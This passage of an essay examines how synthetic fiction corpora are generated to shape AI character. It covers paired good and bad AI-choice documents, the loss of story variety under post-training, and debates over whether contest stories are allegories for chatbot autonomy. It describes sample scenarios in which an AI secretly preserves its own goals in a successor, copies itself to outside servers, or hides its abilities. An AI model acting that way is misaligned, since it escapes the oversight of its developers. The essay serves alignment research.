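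The template also lets the beings struggle, make minor mistakes and suffer real losses for doing the right thing, and it requires their values to show in choices that have consequences. It specifically calls for stories and "not sermons about virtue", which suggests that the models had been writing sermons. Conflict was harder to produce, because some of the principles called for villains that the models tended to avoid writing.

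### A document for every choice

Tice and colleagues were running an experiment, so they needed tighter control than either of these projects. They wanted documents in which an AI faces a dangerous choice and chooses well, and matching documents in which it chooses badly.

Tice and colleagues started from existing writing about AI risk, including podcast transcripts, essays and *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of rapid AI progress. Claude Opus 4.5 read a source text and wrote short scenarios based on it, each with one good option and one bad one. For example, in one passage of *AI 2027*, an AI plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Claude turned this into a question about whether an AI designing its successor should give it the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The researchers found that working from source texts made the scenarios more varied, although Claude sometimes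 invented part of the passage it was supposed to be quoting.

Another model then turned each of 2,671 scenarios into documents. Its instructions specified a form, such as a news article, a lecture, a film summary or a passage from a science fiction thriller. They also gave the situation, the action the AI took, the action it did not take and the topics to touch on. The document had to explain why the AI took the first action and would not have taken the second, without repeating the wording of either. The researchers could get the opposite document just by swapping the two actions.

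GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote the 558,897 documents in an early version of the corpus. The final version has 14.9 million documents and about 11 billion tokens, written by those two models and four others, all post-trained. Tice and colleagues estimate that a corpus of this size and quality costs between $4,000 and $8,000 to generate. Hyperstition AI spent more than $5,000 on roughly a billion tokens, so its fiction cost at least about seven times as much per token. Having small models write short documents in one pass is much cheaper than having models plan, write and edit a novel.

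In the sample documents that Tice and colleagues print, the models were good at making the AI take the specified action, but they also left parts of the prompt in the text. A film summary has a section headed "Why It Would Not Choose the Other Path (Paraphrased)", where the last word is plainly left over from the instruction to paraphrase. In a mock research paper, an AI reviewing code never considers a certain motive, "as suggested in the alternative action", which refers to a field in the prompt that the paper's readers could not have seen.

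Specifying only the action also let the models invent the reasons for it. In one of the good examples, a lecturer describes an AI that has already copied itself to outside servers and now refuses computing power from a foreign government. The lecturer approves because the AI cares about human welfare, but also because it wants to keep its autonomy. Few developers would want to teach the second reason. A review like Anthropic's fourth layer might have caught it, though the cost would add up over 14.9 million documents.

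The documents also show signs of safety training. A textbook chapter about an AI that hides its abilities opens with an assurance that the goal is "not to endorse deception". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) generates documents that show an AI behaving terribly on purpose, using a prompt that specifies truly malicious conduct and "not a watered-down or polite version". If disclaimers are common in the bad half of Tice and colleagues' corpus and rare in the good half, the two halves differ in more than the AI's choice.

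### Could a base model have followed the same specification?

A developer could try prompting a base model with finished examples, each made up of four fields followed by the document, and then the fields for a new document. The model would probably write something in the right form about the right situation.

A base model would have trouble meeting every condition at once. If it met each of five conditions (form, situation, action, explanation and topics) 80% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of its drafts would meet all five, and a corpus of 14.9 million documents would take about 45 million drafts. Someone would also have to check each draft against its own specification, which is slower than checking whether an AI character behaved well in general.

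The ban on repeating the options' wording would be especially hard to enforce with a base model. Having both options in the opening would make the model more likely to repeat their exact words, and telling it not to would do little good. The action not taken causes a similar problem. The label tells an assistant that the AI in the story must not take that action, but a base model would treat the text as a description of an AI secretly preserving its own goals, in a context where a story about that would be natural.

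Filtering could also spoil the experiment. If a base model wrote betrayals more reliably than honest choices, a filter would accept many stories about betrayal and only a few about honesty. Those few might differ in other ways, such as being shorter or set in calmer places. A difference between the two target models could then come from length or setting rather than the AI character's choice.

This judgment is based on how base models work, since Tice and colleagues don't report trying one. A strong base model with well-chosen examples might do better than one would expect from these figures. A developer who only wants good stories also doesn't need matched pairs or a fixed choice in each document. If a base model ignored half the specification and wrote an excellent story about something else, the story wouldn't meet Tice and colleagues' requirements, but Anthropic might still be able to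 use it.

### Variety has to come from the prompt

All three projects put a great deal of work into varying their requests, because an assistant's answers to the same request are too much alike. Anthropic has Claude build a tree of document types, Hyperstition AI draws from lists, and Tice and colleagues start from other people's essays and interviews. Smaller projects vary their requests too. The pipeline in *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, built for Google's Gemini, starts from a short list of traits and spreads them across Reddit threads, emails, blog posts and research papers.

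Information theory gives a way to see what this can achieve. Entropy, written H, measures in bits how unpredictable something is. If D is a document drawn from the corpus and P is the prompt behind it, then

H(D) = I(D; P) + H(D | P)

The first term, I(D; P), is the variety that comes from the prompts, and the second is the variety that remains when the prompt stays the same. The second term is small for an assistant with strong habits, so the developer has to increase the first. The first term can't exceed H(P), the variety of the prompts. Hyperstition has 128,000 equally likely combinations of form, role and setting, so its limit is about 17 bits. The corpus falls short of that limit whenever the assistant ignores the form, role or setting it was given.

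The number of bits doesn't show which parts of the stories vary, though. A corpus with a thousand settings could have plenty of bits even if the AI character gave the same speech about honesty in every story. *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes a corpus that combines variety and sameness deliberately. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 2,500 documents on many subjects but used consistent phrases about animal welfare to keep the message constant. In a story corpus, the same thing can happen by accident, because developers tend to vary what is easy to list, such as the city or century, which takes only a few words in a template. It's much harder to list ways for a conversation to go wrong, or ways to end a story without the AI explaining what it has learned, so developers usually leave those to the assistant.

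## How much variety does safety tuning remove, and why?

Much of the sameness in assistants' stories comes from post-training. Preference training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the model.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

In preference training, developers reward the model for answers that raters like and penalize it for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model as it was before this stage. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. If r(y) is the score of story y, and β sets the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximize

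average of r(y) − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p is the model's distribution over stories and p_ref is the reference model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p(y) / p_ref(y)) over the stories that the model writes, and it grows as the model moves away from the reference. The distribution that maximizes the whole expression is

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is that the first expression equals β ln Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*). A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice of p is p*. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on the raters' pairs directly, aims at the same optimum.

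Suppose the reference model has ten equally likely plots for the hospital story. Raters score one of them, in which the AI confesses and the manager thanks it, one point higher than the other nine. With β = 0.25, training multiplies the weight of that plot by exp(4), or about 55. Its probability rises from 10% to 55/(55 + 9), about 86%, and each of the others falls to 1.6%. The effective number of plots, which counts rare plots for less than common ones, is the exponential of the entropy:

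N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

It falls from 10 to about 2.

A one-point difference in score is a modest preference. In the statistical model that developers usually fit to raters' choices, it means raters pick the favored plot over any given alternative about 73% of the time, or 2.7 times as often. With β = 1, the trained model would write the favored plot 2.7 times as often as any given alternative, and the effective number of plots would still be above 9. With β = 0.25, it would write the favored plot 55 times as often, even though the raters' preferences are the same. Real training uses noisy scores and stops before reaching the optimum, so these figures are only illustrative.

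### Raters like familiar writing

The example works only if raters agree, at least mildly, about which plot is better, and that agreement may come mostly from a shared preference for the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this preference is a basic cause of lost variety, because it is systematic and raters' choices become the training data. According to a summary of that work in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to choose the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct.

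Suppose raters have no preference among the plots except for a familiarity bonus of α × ln p_ref(y). The formula's optimum is then proportional to p_ref(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the power is 3, and three plots with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 78%, 17% and 5%. This is the same calculation as sampling at a temperature of one third, except that it applies to whole stories instead of single tokens.

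*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much simpler task. It compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions. Three were successive training stages of an open recipe called Tulu, and the fourth was Meta's own assistant. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favored 7, and Meta's assistant gave it most of the time. The base models' answers were much closer to an even spread, but 7 was their most common answer too, so tuning had apparently exaggerated an existing preference.

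West and Potts then tested poetry, using the 70-billion-parameter base model, Meta's assistant and the fully trained Tulu model. Each wrote five poems on each of four topics: coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Paid raters compared the poems in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics. It never wrote the most pleasant one, and its poem was preferred overall on one topic. Across the poems, preference rose with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and was nearly unrelated to originality (−0.08). Training on these raters' preferences would therefore reward pleasant poems without increasing originality.

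If all three models had been equally likely to win each originality contest, the base model would have won all four only one time in 81. But each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons per contest, so any single winner is uncertain. The poems were also just four lines long, too short for a plot. And a contest for the best poem doesn't measure how much a model's poems differ from one another, which matters most for a corpus.

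### Which stage of training does it?

In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) compared how varied the stories of base models and assistants are. They took 53 story ideas from a Reddit writing forum and had each model write 50 stories of up to 500 tokens for each idea. Each story started from the first 20 tokens of a different human answer, because without them base models often repeated themselves or wrote something that wasn't a story. For all five models tested, the assistant's stories were less varied than the base model's.

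For two of the five, OLMo and OLMo 2, Ai2 has released a checkpoint after each stage of training. In these two, DPO caused the largest loss of variety, supervised fine-tuning caused a smaller one, and a last stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers changed little. The chat format also reduced variety, since the same assistants wrote more varied stories when they continued plain text than when they answered a request in a chat. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) also connects chat templates with a loss of diversity.

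Supervised fine-tuning can remove more variety than preference training does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two lines of assistants built on the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, and lost most of their variety during this supervised fine-tuning. The Instruct models learned from a wider range of sources and lost much more at the preference training (DPO) stage.

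The base model's 16 answers to a story prompt amounted to 6.9 effectively different stories, compared with about 2.6 for each of the two finished assistants. This measure is like the effective number of plots but also allows for partial similarity. The assistants' vocabulary hadn't shrunk. By one measure of word variety, the Think model's stories scored 0.80 and the base model's 0.23, so the Think model was telling similar stories in different words. A developer who checks a corpus only for repeated phrases would miss this similarity.

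In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a larger model (OLMo, with 32 billion parameters) and longer fiction. They cut published human stories off partway through and had four checkpoints of the model write five continuations each. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each training stage in the two studies. The figures from Karouzos and colleagues cover 15 tasks, only one of which was fiction, and those from Li and colleagues are for stories from *The New Yorker*.

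| What the study measured | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, Think models (Karouzos and colleagues) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Meaning, Instruct models (Karouzos and colleagues) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Style across different stories (Li and colleagues) | 14% | 8% | 9% |
| Continuations of the same opening (Li and colleagues) | 83% | 37–43% | 37–43% |

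The last row is closest to the situation of a developer who sends the same request many times, and most of the loss in that row came with DPO. The drop in stylistic variety came earlier, but some of it may be due to the change of format, since the base model continued raw text and the other three answered an instruction. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, also saw an early change. They took very short stories from each stage of two model families and measured how well an unrelated base model could predict each next token. The stories became 7 to 9% less surprising per token in one family and about 25% less in the other, almost entirely at supervised fine-tuning. This measures how predictable each story is, which isn't quite the same as how similar the stories are to each other.

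Supervised fine-tuning can reduce variety even without raters. A model trained to imitate two teachers learns the range of what they write, so if both mostly write the same few plots, the model will too. Further training can partly reverse this loss. The Instruct models started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost variety, and training on broader data restored about 40% of what it had lost on a typical task.

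Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards for tasks like mathematics and coding. These models kept essentially all of the base model's variety in stories. The formula would predict this, since a reward for correct algebra gives every plot the same score and so doesn't change how often the model writes each one. The result also suggests that whether reinforcement learning harms fiction depends on what developers reward.

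None of these experiments separates safety training from the rest of post-training, so "safety tuning reduces variety" is a loose summary of evidence about the whole process that turns a base model into an assistant. The Think models lost most of their variety while learning to reason, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests. Refusal training could still remove particular kinds of story, such as those with a persuasive villain, but this would barely change an average over ordinary writing prompts.

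### The policeman's directions

The repetition is easier to see in an example than in a number like 2.6. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, gave GPT-4 the first part of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. In 50 of them, the policeman tells the man to take the second left, and in 18, the second right. A bakery is a landmark in 16. Any one of these continuations would look fine in a corpus, and the repetition is noticeable only to someone who reads several.

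To measure this, Xu and colleagues split stories into short segments. For each segment, a model wrote 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point in the story, and GPT-4 judged whether the segment's plot element appeared in each one. An element's score is the negative logarithm of the share of alternatives that contain it, averaged over the starting points, with more weight on the early ones. An element that appears in half of the alternatives scores about 0.7, and one that appears in only 1 of 20 scores about 3. In a published example, elements that never reappeared scored 13.8, so a story's average depends heavily on how many of its elements are unique.

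Human stories scored much higher than those by GPT-4 and by the assistant version of Llama 3, both for Reddit story ideas and for summaries of television episodes. The scoring favors people somewhat, because it compares their plots only with the models' alternatives, not with other people's. A hundred people continuing the Kafka story without having read it might also send the man to the second left fairly often. Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by scoring Llama 3's stories against alternatives from GPT-4. Scores rose by only 0.6 for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit ones, compared with a gap of more than 6 between people and Llama 3, so the two assistants were largely repeating each other's plots.

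That's discouraging for a developer who hopes to get variety by using several assistants, as Tice and colleagues did with six. It's weaker evidence about base models, because Xu and colleagues didn't test any. GPT-4's base model might have written more varied policemen, or it might have mentioned the second left just as often.

### Is the lost variety worth having?

Some of the variety that post-training removes is unwanted, like the variety in a string of random letters. In the study by Li and colleagues, the base model's continuations varied in style about six times as much as the human ones, and the finished assistant's varied about half as much as the human ones. The base model was therefore further from human writing in this respect than the assistant was.

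Emotional content followed a similar pattern. A classifier labeled about 20% of the sentences in the human continuations as showing conflict, compared with 47% for the base model and 7.5% for the finished assistant. The base model's extra variety clearly wasn't all literary range, since it wrote far more conflict than people did. Still, a developer might accept too much conflict more readily than too little, because a filter can remove a pointless fight but can't add a temptation.

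Karouzos and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini compare stories in pairs, and it picked each finished assistant's story over the base model's more than 97% of the time. That result probably exaggerates the difference, because they sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, while the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. Low temperatures make base models more likely to get stuck in loops, which may explain the base model's very low score for word variety. Better settings and a carefully written opening would probably produce better stories from the same model.

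Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, tried to settle the matter by measuring quality and variety together. They had Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and their tuned versions answer 100 creative writing prompts. A judge model rated each story's quality from 0 to 1 and the similarity of pairs of stories on the same scale. The score for a pair is

quality of first × quality of second × (1 − similarity)

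Without the two quality terms, the models with preference training were much less varied than the base models. With those terms included, they scored clearly higher. For example, two base-model stories with a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2 score 0.07, while two assistant stories with a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.7 score 0.19, even though the assistant stories are much more alike.

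This measure suits someone who will use every draft. But a developer building a story corpus can throw bad drafts away, and then needs to know how much the remaining stories differ. Shypula and colleagues could check this for computer programs by running each one to see whether it worked. Among the working programs, models with preference training produced more duplicates than those with only supervised fine-tuning. The preference-trained models still scored higher overall because many more of their programs worked. Shypula and colleagues don't report the same comparison for fiction.

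The ten plots give a rough idea of the trade-off. To get one story with a particular unfavored plot, a developer needs ten drafts on average from the base model and 64 from the safety-tuned one. Suppose that 20% of the base model's drafts are usable and 90% of the tuned model's, whatever the plot. One usable story with that plot then takes 50 drafts from the base model and 71 from the tuned one, so the tuned model needs about 1.4 times as many drafts instead of 6.4 times as many. If 40% of the base model's drafts were usable, it would need only 25, so the comparison depends a lot on how well the developer can prompt it. The calculation also assumes that the developer can recognize and discard duplicates, which is easy for ten named plots and hard for real stories.

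Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to collect stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. For one of their two models, the methods that made the stories less predictable also made some of them incoherent, and they couldn't find enough coherent ones for a clean comparison. The models were small and the stories were very short. A stronger base model should produce incoherent stories less often.

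Their tests of models as judges are useful to anyone filtering stories. When they asked the judges which of two stories was better, post-training hardly increased the preference for predictable writing. When they asked which was more creative, no trained judge could reliably tell a story from the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. A developer who wants to keep unusual stories would do better to ask a small judge model which story is better and measure originality some other way.

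### Longer stories, varied prompts and newer models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short pieces. Nik Khah and Bahreini allowed 220 tokens and Peeperkorn and colleagues 500, far shorter than Anthropic's later stories or Hyperstition AI's novels. Li and colleagues came closer, with published stories of up to 5,000 words, but they always gave their models at least the first 40% of a human story. They expect larger losses when a model starts from nothing. That seems plausible, because a long story has more points at which a model can make its usual choice. But developers usually give a model a detailed plan for a long story, which removes many of those choices.

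Most of these studies generate many stories from one prompt, but a developer who uses each prompt only once or twice cares more about whether different prompts lead to different stories. The wording of the request seems to matter little, since average scores barely changed when Xu and colleagues tried 20 differently worded instructions. The premise matters more, since ideas that led people to write unusual plots tended to do the same for the models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which the prompt also explained more of the differences in originality than the model did. These findings support the effort that Anthropic and Hyperstition AI put into their settings and document types.

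Style may be harder to vary this way. Li and colleagues gave their models story openings from *The New Yorker*, a writing workshop and a website where anyone can publish. The magazine's human writers had a very different style from the other two groups. The finished assistant continued all three in almost the same style, and the largest difference between groups fell from 0.61 to 0.01 on the study's scale. If other assistants do this, requests for a Song Dynasty folk tale and a Depression-era journal could produce different settings in the same voice. Explicitly asking for a style might work better than supplying an opening written in it.

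Asking for several stories at once may also help. When West and Potts had models list ten random numbers instead of giving one, the tuned models spread their answers much more evenly. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four tuned models came closer to an even spread than the base model did. They did this partly by avoiding repeats, which makes a sequence less random but is what a developer wants in a batch of stories. The result indirectly supports Anthropic's practice of having Claude write several documents in one context window.

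The first reports of lost variety concerned models that are now obsolete. Peeperkorn and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found it in the chat version of Llama 2. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) found that a newer version of GPT-3.5 told more generic and repetitive stories than OpenAI's earlier aligned models. The problem persists in newer models. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno asked four assistants available in April 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write a story, with no further instructions. About half of the 20,000 stories contained a lighthouse.

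The gap is widest for a bare request like that, and its size varies between models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the human text they are meant to match, and that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety. Li and colleagues compared base and assistant versions of three other models, from Alibaba, Meta and Google. Emotional intensity fell in all three, but stylistic variety fell less consistently than in OLMo.

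The comparisons between base models and assistants also only cover models of up to 70 billion parameters, well below the size of the strongest models of late 2026. Hamilton and Mimno found that large and small assistants from the same company tell similar stories, which suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem. Only Anthropic could make the comparison for Claude. A reasonable next step for everyone else would be to give DeepSeek's V4-Flash-Base and the assistant built from it the same few hundred premises, discard the failures from both, and count how many different stories each produces per dollar.

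## What voice does an assistant bring to a story about an AI?

Stories with different plots can still sound as if one person wrote them all. The same names come up, the narrator explains what everyone has learned, and the last paragraph settles every question. When an AI writes a story whose main character is also an AI, some readers think it is writing about itself.

### Falling in love with an artificial human

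*Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) compared how people and assistants write about artificial beings. In June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, 250 American crowdworkers each continued a two-sentence opening in which a human creates an artificial human, and then either the creator or someone else falls in love with it. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote 40 stories from the same openings.

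The assistants' stories were very alike. Typically, a brilliant inventor in a gleaming future city builds a being that nobody can tell from a human. A romance follows, society has doubts, and the final paragraph declares that "love knows no boundaries". In two of the GPT-4 stories that Beguš discusses, the artificial human is called Leo and the woman who loves him is called Isla. GPT-4 used both names again when she returned to it in May 2024. Meta's Llama 3, which she tried at the same time, wrote stories almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's. One of them features a Dr. Liam Chen. Anthropic later banned the surname Chen from its own documents.

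The crowdworkers wrote about a wider range of subjects, including loneliness (25 stories), grief (11 stories) and violence toward both people and machines. In one story, an android named Sarah keeps house for a man called Robert for years. When he dies in his sleep, she waits for him to get up, then calls the fire department, erases everything she has learned from him and shuts down. The writer adds no comment, and a reader learns more about the android from that ending than they would from a remark about boundaries. But many of the crowdworkers wrote badly, and one ended a story about murder for profit with "the moral of this story is". Beguš judged the weaker human stories to be about as good as the assistants'.

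The assistants' attitude to AI may be the more useful result for a developer. Their stories were overwhelmingly optimistic about technology, and the love affair seldom failed. This is weak evidence that an assistant will write benevolent AIs without much prompting, even if its pretraining text was full of murderous ones. It is weak because a prompt about falling in love already favors a likable machine. The narrator also praised the artificial humans for their intelligence, beauty and grace but showed them doing little to deserve it, whereas a story corpus needs an AI character who makes decisions.

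Post-training may also affect what assistants write about, as well as how they write it. A quarter of GPT-4's stories had same-sex couples, compared with 7% of the crowdworkers' and none of GPT-3.5's. Beguš told Pohl, a writer for the university, that developers' choices during value training can override the values in the training data. She had no base version of GPT-4 to compare, so the role of post-training here is an inference, but it seems unlikely that new pretraining text alone would have produced such a large increase.

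### Six versions of each story

Those models are now old, and crowdworkers aren't professional authors. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared stories by newer models with published fiction. They took 10,272 short stories from a collection of digitized books and used a model to infer a writing prompt from each. Five assistants then wrote their own versions: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Including the originals, the collection had 61,608 stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words.

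Russell and colleagues tested whether the assistants told stories differently in ways other than prose style. GPT-5.1 reduced each of 600 sampled stories to a structured summary of its characters, events and timeline, compared the six versions of each premise, and proposed questions on which they differed. Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 of these questions about every story. The researchers removed 47 questions that depended on style and trained a classifier on the answers to the rest to separate human from machine stories. Its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 93.2 out of 100, compared with 96.0 when the style questions were included.

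They also had Gemini edit the clichés and purple prose out of 278 of its own stories. The classifier's score on these fell only from 95.5 to 93.9, so a developer who bans stock phrases will probably get the same kind of story in cleaner sentences. The table shows some of the largest differences, as shares of stories, with the five assistants averaged.

| Feature of the story | Human authors | Assistants |
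|---|---|---|
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Characters debate philosophy | 34% | 59% |
| There are no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| The resolution is a new understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Characters show feelings mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
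| Characters' feelings are mainly named outright | 29% | 8% |

Each assistant also had its own habits. Gemini wrote the tidiest endings, and GPT often used gossip to advance the plot. Events escalated less in Claude's stories than in any other writer's, and Claude often added epilogues. In Claude's version of the hospital story, the records manager might make the offer once, politely, and the story might then skip to a calm morning a year later.

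Some of the gap may come from the prompts. The model that wrote them had instructions to keep each story's main characters, setting and thematic direction in one concise prompt. Prompts like this usually omit subplots and may state a theme that the author only implied. The assistants then wrote single-track stories with explicit themes. This is a reason to doubt that the figures measure only a difference between people and machines. It matters less for predicting what a story corpus will look like, because developers' prompts, such as Hyperstition's, also state the theme.

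A more serious limitation is that Russell and colleagues didn't test a base model. Published authors differ from assistants in many ways besides post-training, such as having had editors. A base model given the same premises might also have written few subplots. The checking was also weak, since Gemini answered the questions about all the stories, including its own. Two people mostly agreed with Gemini on a sample of the questions, but the sample came from only 12 stories.

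### The Unslop contest

Hyperstition AI ran its Unslop contest in 2026 to find out whether better prompting could fix such faults. Entrants designed the system of prompts, and a model had to write a story of 500 to 10,000 words without any human editing. According to the entrant rhorst in *Machining Friction*, the organizers bought each entrant a Claude subscription by default, so the entries may show more about Claude than about assistants in general.

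The same essay proposes that the trouble with AI fiction is its interchangeable parts. Its example is a line from an earlier story by an OpenAI model, in which the AI narrator says, "I am nothing if not a democracy of ghosts". Asked for alternatives, ChatGPT gave "a republic of voices", "a congress of whispers" and nine others. rhorst thinks any of them would have worked equally well, and that the characters and plot are just as interchangeable.

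The finalists seem to have made limited progress. On the forum The Motte, one finalist said most of the improvement came from giving the model a large sample of their own writing. Another user complained that the stories piled up metaphors, such as three in a row to describe a taste of almost nothing. In an early verdict, Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* called the results not slop but "not especially good".

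Readers disagreed about the hidden allegories that Gwern found in many of the entries. One of Gwern's examples is an untitled story about an elf who produces endless text, struggling to do what other elves do naturally with their bodies. Another is "The Tallyman", about an uncanny debt collector who must take exactly what he is owed. Gwern reads "The Tallyman" and "Last Call" as arguments for giving chatbots more autonomy and removing their guardrails.

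In the Hacker News thread started by the user networked, one reader had just finished "The Tallyman" and could find no allegory in it. They thought the obsession was the critic's, and that Senator McCarthy would have found Communism in half of the same stories. A second reader agreed that the Tallyman was an AI but couldn't find the moral. Someone who appears to be Gwern replied that the creature sounds like a clerk who has said "may I help you" ten thousand times, and that a woman traps it by arguing from its own nature, much as users try to talk a chatbot out of its rules. They added that the creature shows something close to regret as it collects, which suggests that the rules are at fault and that it would be merciful without them.

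These details fit an assistant, but they also fit folk tales. Creatures bound by strict rules are common there, people often beat them by turning the rules against them, and Death is often courteous and a little sorry. The details count as evidence only if they are rarer in stories that have nothing to do with AI. The claim about autonomy is even weaker. The characters in "The Tallyman" respond to the danger with more preparation and tighter control, which the defender explains as irony. That reading makes the claim hard to disprove, because a story that favors control would count as an argument against control, just as a story that opposes it would.

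"The Sign Painter", a story by Claude Mythos Preview, shows how much interpretations can differ. It appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) when the model launched, and is probably one of two stories there that Gwern also considers allegories. A craftsman spends 39 years resenting customers who want plain signs, and keeps his more beautiful versions on a shelf. After watching an apprentice suffer the same disappointment, he comes to see the plain sign as a gift to the customer and stops being angry. A critic on the blog Coagulopath (2026) also thinks the story expresses a chatbot's values, but finds them creepy for a different reason. This critic takes the lesson to be that people should be useful and keep their talents to themselves. If the painter stands for an assistant, he has accepted his constraints, which is nearly the opposite of pleading for autonomy.

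People also disagree about where the allegories would come from. According to Common Reader, Gwern thinks slight biases add up over many tokens and pull a story toward the assistant's preoccupations, even when the prompt is for martial arts comedy. Common Reader finds this unsurprising, since so much human writing is about writing. The material entrants supply may be a simpler explanation. rhorst, for example, planned to give the model theory, research and personal essays about AI. A model with that much about AI in its context might well write about AI even without any bias from post-training.

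### What would settle it

Suppose that readers flag a share r of the stories as allegories about assistants. If they recognize a real allegory with probability s, and see one in an innocent story with probability f, the true share is

a = (r − f) / (s − f)

Gwern's *‘Unslop AI fiction contest’ directory* lists 18 texts by finalists and semifinalists, and Gwern names six contest stories as examples. If those six were the full count, r would be a third. With s at 90%, the true share would also be about a third if f were 5%, but only 6% if f were 30%. The McCarthy objection amounts to saying that f is high, but nobody in the thread measured f.

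Old human stories would provide a baseline for how often readers find allegories the author didn't intend. An author who published in 1995 can't have been writing about the life of a chatbot assistant, so readers who find that allegory in the story are supplying it themselves. The anthology stories that Russell and colleagues used would suit this well, but the crowdworkers' stories wouldn't, because they are openly about artificial humans.

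A full test would give an assistant and its base model the same few hundred premises, none of them involving an AI. If both wrote allegories equally often, the cause would be the pretraining text or the premises. If only the assistant did, post-training would be the likely cause. The base model should be one trained before assistants' writing became common on the web, since otherwise it may have picked up the theme from that writing.

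The readers shouldn't know who wrote each story or what the researchers suspect. They should answer fixed questions, such as whether a character serves others under rules it didn't choose, and whether the outcome favors loosening those rules. A few decoy questions, such as whether the story is really about marriage or Communism, would show how readily these readers find hidden meanings. If 20% of human stories and 35% of assistants' stories got a yes, the researchers would need about 140 stories from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so the contest's 18 texts are far too few. Russell and colleagues have released 51,336 machine-written stories, so the researchers would mainly still need stories from the base model.

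Developers have a practical reason to care whether the allegories are real. If they are, a corpus meant to make a model comfortable with human oversight could contain many stories about sympathetic creatures who suffer because of the rules that bind them.

### When the voice suits the story

An assistant's voice can suit this kind of fiction. The AI character is often supposed to resemble an assistant, because the target model will become one, and *Story Imprinting* found that models took on more from characters like them. Anthropic's rewriting instructions call for text that reads as if its author had absorbed the constitution, so some moral earnestness is expected.

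Several of the habits in the table are also useful here. Developers want the AI's own choice to resolve the plot, usually want that choice to be clearly right, and want a narrator who gives the AI's reasons. A magazine editor might cut the paragraph in which the hospital's records system works out why it has to report its error, but that paragraph may be the most valuable one in the story for training.

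Other habits don't suit even the AI character. Assistants often resolve a plot through acceptance, so the records system could make peace with its mistake before anyone has corrected the chart. They also tend to express fear as a tight chest or a cold sweat, though a records system has no body. An AI's self-criticism is easier to follow when the narrator names the feeling. A developer can probably fix both problems in the request by requiring that the story include the report to the inspectors and that the narrator describe the AI's state of mind in plain words.

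The other characters are harder to fix. Suppose a night nurse is at the end of a double shift when the records system tells her about the missing allergy. An assistant might have her answer, "Thank you for telling me. Mistakes happen, but honesty is what keeps our patients safe." A tired nurse would more likely swear and ask which bed. The first answer makes the confession look free of consequences, and it has the nurse state the story's moral when she has more urgent things to think about. A records manager who talks this way is a bigger problem, since the temptation depends on what the manager says.

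A uniform voice could also blur what the target model learns. If a way of speaking is evidence of character, as the persona selection model implies, its strength depends on the ratio

p(assistant's voice | the AI character) / p(assistant's voice | anyone else)

If the nurse, the manager and the AI all sound like Claude, the ratio is close to 1, and the voice no longer helps connect good conduct with the AI in particular. The target model would even see examples in which someone who sounds like Claude proposes falsifying a medical record. This is a prediction from the theory, but the effect could be too small to matter.

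A developer can easily check for the problem by removing the names from a scene's dialogue and asking a reader or another model to identify the speaker of each line. In a scene with three speakers who talk equally often, random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The test should leave out lines whose content reveals the speaker, such as a suggestion to alter the log, which only the manager would make.

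## Can an assistant write a convincing villain, temptation or danger?

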